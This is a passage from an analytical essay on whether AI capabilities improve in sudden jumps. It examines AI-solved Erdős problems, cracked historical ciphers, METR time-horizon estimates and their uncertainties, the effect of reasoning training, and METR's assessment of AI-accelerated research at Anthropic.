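Some evidence points to low effort. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that many mathematicians had dismissed AI models as too error-prone to be useful, and began to experiment with them only after the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Mathematicians had therefore been using the models seriously for less than a year when the large results began. The results were also cheap, and once the model existed, somebody only had to give it the problems. Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of computing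 per problem, which they very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

Some of the proofs also suggest that human mathematicians had neglected known techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He recognised it in the AI's solutions to two problems that were about as far apart as he could imagine. In May an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that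 nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Each specialist knows only a few areas well, so a technique known in one area may go untried in another for decades. A model that has read about all of them can try it. This resembles a catch-up jump, except that the borrowed methods are mathematical. Aaronson also credits the papers in the release with clever new ideas in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), so borrowing doesn't explain all of the results.

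The evidence for better models is stronger. In an interview with Epoch AI early in 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as an easy or middling Olympiad question. He expected that a model asked to search for interesting new examples in algebraic geometry would fail essentially every time, and he thought models were weak in number theory. By October a model was settling famous questions in number theory. People who knew the field well had already tried earlier models, and those models could not do the work, so the delay was not due to a lack of attempts.

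First Proof, a set of ten problems, allows a more direct comparison. Leading mathematicians contributed the problems from their own research and had not published the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten in February. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls those attempts a "chaotic sprint", with human prompting that broke the rules. In July OpenAI reported that a newer model could handle problems of this type with a simple prompting strategy. Results improved while the effort per problem fell, which is the opposite of what one would expect if neglect had been the main obstacle.

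Most of AI's results were not counterexamples, which suggests that its main contribution was not patient searching. Many conjectures say that something holds in every case, and one exception is enough to refute them, so a tireless search can succeed without much insight. Leech and colleagues found that only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

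The record of discoveries can jump without a sudden improvement in models. The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index can illustrate this with an invented example in which 4,000 open problems are equally hard, the slope is 1 and each new model is two units more capable than the last.

| Model's capability relative to the problems | Share solved | Problems solved out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
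| 6 units below | 0.25% | 10 |
| 4 units below | 1.8% | 72 |
| 2 units below | 12% | 477 |
| Equal | 50% | 2,000 |

Each release improves capability by the same amount, but the number of solutions rises from ten, which hardly anyone would notice, to hundreds within two releases. Open problems are especially likely to show this pattern because people have already solved the easier ones, and a model solves almost none of the rest until it is close to the level of the best mathematicians.

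The jump in mathematics was therefore probably mostly a threshold effect, with some catching up between distant branches. This conflicts with the premise that past jumps came from neglect, unless a new general method caused the models' improvement. Training models to reason at length is the obvious candidate. If ordinary growth in computing power and data brought the models past the threshold, the claim that only new general methods can cause jumps is wrong in at least this field.

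### Historical ciphers

Historical ciphers are a much smaller field. Archives hold many coded letters by diplomats, soldiers and spies, and a few scholars and hobbyists try to read them. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP news report, describes how general-purpose models changed the field within weeks.

An 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals contained a cipher of two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. It lay unread in an online archive until Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, solved it in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The letter gave the positions of French and allied troops. Church says he needed to learn very little about code-breaking or the period. The work could have taken weeks by hand, and he says historians have more important things to do, so "many ciphers like this often sit unattended".

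Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, checked Church's solution. He told AFP in October that people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. He expects some hard ones to stay unsolved for years because there is too little related material for AI to work with, which makes them more like a field short of data than a neglected field.

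Another case shows why someone has to check the solutions. In 1653 the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart ended a book with two lines of 32 numbers each. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 found a reading in 44 minutes without help. Earlier attempts had used standard methods such as counting how often each number occurs. The model detected that the cipher directly follows a set of 32 petitions and that Urquhart himself had stressed the number 32. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, cited this as an example of AI's skill at searching and testing, but a reader of that post linked to a detailed refutation. Because the cipher has only 64 numbers, a wrong rule can also produce a plausible message.

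The ciphers fit the definition of a catch-up jump better than anything in mathematics. Few people worked on them, and outsiders who knew little about the field overtook its specialists with tools that came from elsewhere. Researchers had been developing AI models specifically for old ciphers, but the wave of solutions came when companies released stronger general models.

That timing makes the case harder to classify. By September 2026, chatbots had been public for almost four years, and Tomokiyo's list was online for anyone to try. If lack of attention had been the only obstacle, earlier models should have solved some of the ciphers. Either few people tried them or the earlier models were not good enough, and running an older model on the solved ciphers would help settle which. No one has published a yearly rate of earlier solutions, so the jump can't be measured in years of past progress.

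OpenAI had not yet released Astra on 1 August, and by mid-October most of the list was gone, so the field caught up with the new model in at most eleven weeks. Computer Go, by contrast, went years without a well-funded team. If other small fields behave like ciphers, catch-up jumps have not stopped, but they now come soon after each major release, and people may see them as part of it.

### Availability and serious use

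Ciphers had two advantages that many fields lack. The problem was already online in a form a model could use, and a correct solution was easy to recognize because it turned gibberish into a readable message about troop movements. Using AI in any field also requires choosing a worthwhile problem and finding a way to check the answer. METR points out that even when a discovery seems to have needed no expertise and the prompt was generic, people may still have used their expertise to select the problem, train the model or verify the result.

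Other work on old documents has needed much more preparation. The AFP report also describes a project on the medieval archives of Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, where historians trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 pages of abbreviated Latin. The system gets 88% to 94% of characters right. The historians estimate that doing this by hand would have taken several decades.

Heavy use of AI can also produce very little. Litt counted 12 or 13 papers about the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in one section of a public archive over two months in autumn 2025. All but one were nonsense, most likely written with AI. Anyone who measured AI use in the field by the number of papers would have concluded that the field was getting a lot of attention. METR saw a similar ambiguity in its own data. Monthly submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, rose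 from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but this doesn't show that people were making more discoveries.

The companies that own the strongest models also decide which fields get them first. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results in August alongside a programme to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of the company's best ChatGPT models. But the ten results came from a model that those researchers could not yet use, as did the 372 in October. Mathematics suits the companies because computers can check the proofs and everyone recognises a famous problem. A field without those attractions gets the model later, on general release, and then depends on someone like Church to take an interest.

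Most public records leave out failed attempts, which would help show whether a problem is difficult or has been neglected. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten August results but had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried. The October release gave a total of about 4,000 problems, which allowed a success rate to be calculated. Nobody has published such a total for Stockfish or integer programming. If developers had run strong models on thousands of possible improvements and found almost nothing, their flat records would suggest that existing methods have little left to offer. If they had tried only a few dozen, a serious effort could still produce a large jump.

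## Timed tests of long tasks

Most of the October results in mathematics came from a single prompt and a few hours of computing. Much human work takes longer and has more ways to go wrong. An engineer moving a hospital's records to a new database may need a month, and a bad decision on the second day may cause no trouble until the twentieth. *Long-horizon agency* is the ability to pursue a goal through days or weeks of steps that depend on earlier ones. If general models lack it, they lack it in every field, so a method that supplied it could cause jumps in many fields at once.

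According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a job but to struggle to string many steps together. They could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote assistant. METR tracks the ability to complete long tasks with the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

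### How METR computes a time horizon

METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the AI and times them working as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no usable human times, an expert estimates the length. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks each result.

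Each model then attempts every task several times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, using much the same equation as the Epoch Capabilities Index:

success rate = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and the slope *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the success rate is 50%. Suppose a model gets these invented results:

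| Length of task for a person | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 11% |

With a slope of 1, the odds of success equal *h* ÷ *t*. A two-hour horizon fits these results because it gives odds of 8 to 1 on the shortest tasks, 2 to 1 on the next, then 1 to 2 and 1 to 8. The curve passes through 50% at two hours, although no task in the example takes two hours. It passes through 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, at 30 minutes. Real curves can be shallower. In March 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time was only a little over one hour.

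A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a measured horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

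METR doesn't count a job as long if many workers could split it up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new fault.

### Estimates from 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Version 1.1 of the test, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and those that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR compared the horizon's doubling time under the two versions.

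| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both versions show faster growth in recent years, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. But the difference between the last two columns comes mainly from the choice of tasks. With the models unchanged, the new task set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper.

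METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated by February, meaning that the best models could already do almost everything in it. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between version 1.1's figures for models from 2023 and from 2024.

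In December 2025, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, was about five hours. As a rough check, going from five hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings, or just under 11 months at 3.6 months each, which is about the time between the two announcements. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculated that the older trend would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month of making forecasts for the year, the researcher found the ones for software much too conservative.

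At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, three doublings would have taken 21 months, so the best models got about ten months ahead of the earlier trend. That gain is much smaller than the chess jump of four or five years, and it was spread over several releases.

Success rates on single tasks change much less smoothly than the average over 228 tasks, which hides sudden jumps. One of METR's public tasks involves training a small chatbot by reinforcement learning. Opus 4.5 failed it every time, and Opus 4.6, released a few months later, succeeded every time. On another task, which asks for a formula that fits some data, the success rate rose from 0% to 83%.

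### How uncertain the estimates are

A few tasks can greatly change the estimate of a model's time horizon. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because this removes its high scores on a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

The fitting method also affects the estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 fails a few tasks that should be very easy, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

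The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. In version 1.1, people had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. The longest times in a noisy list are usually overestimates, which probably raises the measured horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

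The bias is largest for the newest models, so it may account for some of the recent acceleration. If all horizons were too high by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. The bias can't account for much of the long-run trend, because a 60% error is small next to the rise from GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes to many hours.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, they fitted a flexible curve in which difficulty could rise quickly or slowly with human time but never fall. To test it, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results they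 had set aside. The flexible curve predicted better than one with METR's assumption on all 12 measures they tried.

Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model with a three-minute horizon therefore needs only a small improvement to reach 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold gain, but it requires a much larger improvement.

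An invented example shows how this can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit each time a task doubles in length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only one unit in total. A new model comes out every seven months, and each is one unit more capable than the last.

| Release | Capability | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 minute |
| Second | 1 | 2 minutes |
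| Third | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fourth | 3 | 1 hour |
| Fifth | 4 | 2 hours |

The third release multiplies the horizon by 15, which is almost four doublings. At one doubling every seven months, this would have taken about 27 months, so the chart shows a jump equal to about 20 months of past progress. Yet the third model improved on the second by exactly as much as the second improved on the first.

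METR's chart has no such leap because its straight line averages over the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's underlying ability and rescaled it, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons. They argue that METR's chart may be closer to a measure of general ability on these tasks than to a literal number of minutes, but they do not dispute the exponential growth. The flat stretch may also help explain why the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 when METR changed the tasks, since a slight change in measured ability there greatly changes the horizon.

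Nobody knows whether there are more flat stretches among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the pattern up to a day should continue beyond it. Perhaps a model that can keep track of a two-day project needs little more to manage a two-week one. The horizon would then jump, and observers might credit a new method when there was none. A steep stretch would make steady improvement look like a stall. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so nobody can say whether a new model was a large leap or a small one.

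A leap across a flat stretch would still matter in practice, because many longer tasks would become feasible at about the same time.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. In the other domains it has examined, time horizons grew exponentially at broadly similar rates but from very different levels.

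These differences can be smaller than they look when expressed in years. If one field's horizon is a hundredth of another's, it is between six and seven doublings behind, which is a lag of two years at 3.6 months per doubling. If a team then closed the gap at once by applying existing methods, people in the field would see a hundredfold improvement, but it would be a two-year jump by the measure used for Go and chess. If the field's horizon had been doubling every seven months instead, the same improvement would be a jump of nearly four years.

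In some kinds of work, how long a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to repeat the analysis on questions about videos, where task length was only weakly related to the models' success. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found something similar across a broad range of jobs.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of operating ordinary computer programs, found that the time a task takes people is only partly related to how hard it is for AI. It counted a task as hard for AI if five models earned less than 30% of the available credit on average. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76% were hard for AI, but so were 44% of those that take less than half an hour. By contrast, Opus 4.6 would be expected to complete more than 80% of METR's software tasks that take people less than half an hour. The short computer tasks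 were difficult because the models had to read the screen and respond to what happened on it, and better long-term planning would do little to prevent errors such as misreading a menu.

### Tests on paid work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have a clear scope, need little outside context and come with an automatic check. METR rates them on 16 kinds of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average task scores 3.2 and none scores above 8. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

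The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 kinds of digital work. In October 2025, the best agents completed less than 3% of them to an acceptable standard, although GPT-5, one of the leading models that autumn, already had a horizon of two to four hours on METR's tasks, depending on the version. The completion rate has probably risen a great deal since then, because by late August 2026 Epoch AI's four-axis analysis placed the best models about level with skilled generalists on the axis that includes freelance projects.

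The more recent *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six still fell short of the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. Some of the shortfall may come from context that employees pick up on the job and a model with fixed weights does not.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model.

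Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do. By his numbers, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The same models' benchmark scores would imply task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, on METR's scale. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

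Part of this gap comes from how people measure the tasks. METR's contractors are new to each task, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code, so the same work would count as longer on METR's scale. Impossible tasks could explain more of the gap, an objection that Naam discusses. The invented model above succeeds 80% of the time at 30 minutes. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible for anyone, the model would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. It reaches 94%, or odds of 16 to 1, only at seven and a half minutes, so the impossible tasks would cut the measured length by a factor of four.

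Neither explanation obviously accounts for a factor of 33, and neither explains slow growth. Naam is probably right that a work week on METR's tasks corresponds to far less than a week of ordinary research, but that affects the level of AI ability more than whether it jumps suddenly. If AI performance on messy work lags performance on tidy work by a roughly constant number of doublings, it will improve steadily too. If the lag is growing, as Naam's comparison suggests, the transfer share from tidy to messy work is below one, leaving more and more room for a later catch-up jump. Five months from one company is too little data to settle which is happening.

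### Judgment without fast feedback

METR also tested judgment in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

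A person can score an argument in minutes, so models' weakness at this task does not come from an inability to keep working for days. This suggests that judgment is at least partly a separate gap from long-horizon agency. A plausible reason for the weak judgment is that developers train models on tasks that a program can check, and no program can check whether an argument is good or a research direction is worth a year's work. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

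Ease of checking can't fully explain the uneven results. Developers can test inference code by running it, yet OpenAI's agents failed at most of the complex inference-code tasks. And two tests cover very little of what people mean by judgment, since a model might be poor at ranking philosophical arguments but good at choosing which bug to fix first.

A design either counts as useful or doesn't, so the share of useful designs could climb quickly without any sudden change in the models, as the number of solved mathematics problems probably did. Scores for philosophical arguments can rise gradually, so repeating that test on successive models would give earlier warning of progress.

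Whether models' underlying judgment could improve suddenly depends on where the improvement comes from. It may carry over from training on checkable tasks, in which case judgment should improve with each release, though perhaps slowly. Developers could also pay experts to grade models' decisions, but real outcomes arrive slowly. A laboratory that ran 100 six-month research projects at a time would learn the results of 200 choices a year, while a coding environment can return that many results in minutes.

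Developers might avoid the delay by using old records. Funding bodies and companies have files on thousands of past projects, including what people knew at the start and how the work turned out. A developer who gathered enough of these files from one field could train a model on years of outcomes at once, and the model's judgment in that field might improve suddenly without any new method. However, the records rarely show what would have happened to the projects that nobody funded.

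A method that learned well from late or vague feedback would have a much wider effect, because so many occupations depend on such feedback. It would improve management, research planning and policy advice at the same time, a kind of jump that the exhaustion claim still allows. The steady growth of METR's time horizons is only weak evidence against such a jump, because they mostly measure work that a program can check.

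## Studies of trend breaks after new general methods

The exhaustion claim is compatible with jumps from new general methods, but it doesn't show that such methods cause jumps. Reasoning training is the best recent case to check. OpenAI introduced it with o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and other developers followed within months. Several measures cover the years before and after.

### How reasoning training works

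Before o1, researchers knew that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering, but people mostly prompted models to do this. Reasoning training develops the behaviour through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which can make a model more likely to check a calculation or try another approach. Users can then pay for longer thinking on harder problems.

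Epoch AI notes that developers also began using much more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer in the same few months. Release dates alone can't separate the effects of these changes, so "reasoning training" here means all of them together.

### A step followed by a steeper slope

Since the first reasoning models came out, the best models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates the rate for models without reasoning training at 6 points a year.

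| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (reasoning) | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The record rose by 12.7 points in the six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the past rate of 6 points a year, this would have taken a little over two years, so the record reached that level about 19 months early. This estimate also depends on which past period is used. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the record rose by only three points a year, and at that rate the same level would have been reached almost four years early. But GPT-4's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 121 to 130, so the slower rate is unreliable.

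After o1, eleven more models set records through June 2026, and none beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points. About two fifths of the total gain since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came with o1-mini and o1, and the rest came gradually.

Comparing closely related models gives a cleaner estimate of the step. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as its ordinary model V3, and R1 scored 139.7 to V3's 133.1. The reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025 scored 5.7 points more than the ordinary version. In these two pairs, reasoning training added roughly as much as a year of past progress. But an early reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only one point more than the ordinary version. Some progress would also have come without reasoning training. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released without it in February 2025, scored slightly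 higher than the reasoning model o1-mini.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the trend had changed. It used the index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration.

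Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. The data are therefore stronger evidence that progress sped up than that the trend broke at one point.

### Whether the faster pace would last

METR's time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete with 50% success, show a similar pattern. The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, compares the old doubling time of seven months with a recent one of about three and a half. After two years at the faster pace, horizons would be about ten times as long as under the old trend, a lead equal to roughly two years of progress at the old pace.

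The post predicts a return to the old pace in 2026 or 2027. On this view, the burst of progress came about because reinforcement learning used only a small part of developers' computing power, so they could quickly multiply it by ten without adding much to their total bill. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, another tenfold increase requires a much bigger budget, and the burst would end.

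By November the main measure showed no sign of this and was still doubling about every 3.6 months. But a reader of the post noticed a different pattern in the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. It barely moved for a while after GPT-4, rose rapidly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon drew attention in February 2026, was also on that slope. Reasoning training may therefore have caused a single jump in reliable performance, at least up to early 2026. The 80% measure is noisy because it depends on a few failures at easy tasks.

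### The two-S-curve model

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes a more formal argument for a slowdown. It starts from the idea that a technology improves quickly when it is new and then levels off, following an S-curve. If each new technology multiplies the benefit of the last, a series of S-curves can look like steady exponential growth. Suppose improvements in base models lengthen the time horizon eightfold and then stop, just as reasoning begins to lengthen it by another factor of eight. A chart would show one continuous rise to 64 times the original level, followed by a plateau.

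Their equation for a model's time horizon is

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning).

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own S-curve over time. The constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set how much each ability contributes, and the reasoning term is zero for a model without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, keeps rising until the last curve reaches its turning point, and then levels off.

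The researchers fitted the equation to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Base ability passed its turning point, where growth starts to slow, in November 2024. In the fit, the turning point for reasoning comes in June 2026. This kind of S-curve reaches half its final height at the turning point, so reasoning ability could at most double after that. The forecast stays close to METR's original exponential trend until early July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

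The equation fits the data better than METR's exponential, but it has more parameters, and Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't rigorous. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction. Their fits also show how hard it is to estimate the top of an S-curve from its lower half. A single S-curve they fitted to the same data had its inflection point in June 2025. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes two months later, so this curve should level off below about four and a half hours. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours in December 2025, two months before the paper appeared. Opus 4.5 was not among the 15 models.

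The forecast from two S-curves held up longer but has also done badly. METR's old trend implies a horizon of about 11 hours in early July 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours. By the time Kinniment and colleagues published METR's November update, the best models could complete tasks about a work week long, or 40 hours. If growth had leveled off from 11 hours in July, the horizon would still have been far below that in November. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but the discrepancy is large.

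The Epoch index slightly supports the plateau forecast. Its record score rose by less than one point between late April and early August 2026, when the recent trend would have added almost four. But a pause of about the same length in autumn 2025 ended when Gemini 3 Pro raised the record by almost three points.

The idea behind the model could still be right despite continued growth, because reasoning may have had more room to improve than the early data suggested, or another improvement may have driven the later growth. But if defenders can name a new breakthrough each time growth continues, the forecast becomes as hard to test as the claim that every past jump came from neglect.

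### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI working on AI research is one candidate for the next source of growth. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

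An acceleration of this size adds up slowly. Twelve months at 1.9 times the old rate gave Anthropic less than one extra year of progress at the old rate, a smaller gain than the step from reasoning training.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, but it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It had no decisive evidence about AI's role, Anthropic's staff disagreed about that role, and AI systems had not yet carried out any major model-training work by themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for the 80% figure. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

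When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Part of the gain may have been a single jump. In November, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, which belongs to a larger family of models than Anthropic's Opus line. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted well. In public scores, the estimated acceleration depends heavily on whether that family is included. On the Epoch index, Anthropic's models gained about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They then gained about 16 points a year up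 to Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, or about 22 if the period ends twelve days later with Claude Fable 5. Those rates are about 1.3 and 1.8 times the earlier one.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that public models alone could suggest a jump at Mythos with little change in slope. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they kept rising at the faster rate. Even dprkay's version requires a steeper slope as well as a jump.

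The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests that reasoning training had its full effect later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but neither company sped up twice. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration, it is odd that OpenAI's looked so similar, because AI agents were then too weak to help much with research.

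The timing is a problem for this explanation, because Anthropic had the method well before its acceleration. Its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points more than the company's previous best, a step about as large as the one from o1-mini. Anthropic could still have waited until later that year to use the method on a large scale, which would fit METR's view that factors other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025.

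If METR's 80% figure is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than it speeds up progress, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Progress depends on better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a simple economic model where these matter equally, tripling the pace of improvement through labour alone takes nine times as much labour, because the pace grows with the square root of labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra roughly estimates that AI has had the same effect as making Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

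This would be an unusual general method, because it would raise the rate of many small improvements and might never produce a visible jump. But if faster research leads to better AI researchers, that rate could keep rising. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent this. The exhaustion claim doesn't cover this case, in which progress becomes abrupt because old methods improve faster and faster, not because of any single new method.

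### Google DeepMind's contrasting account

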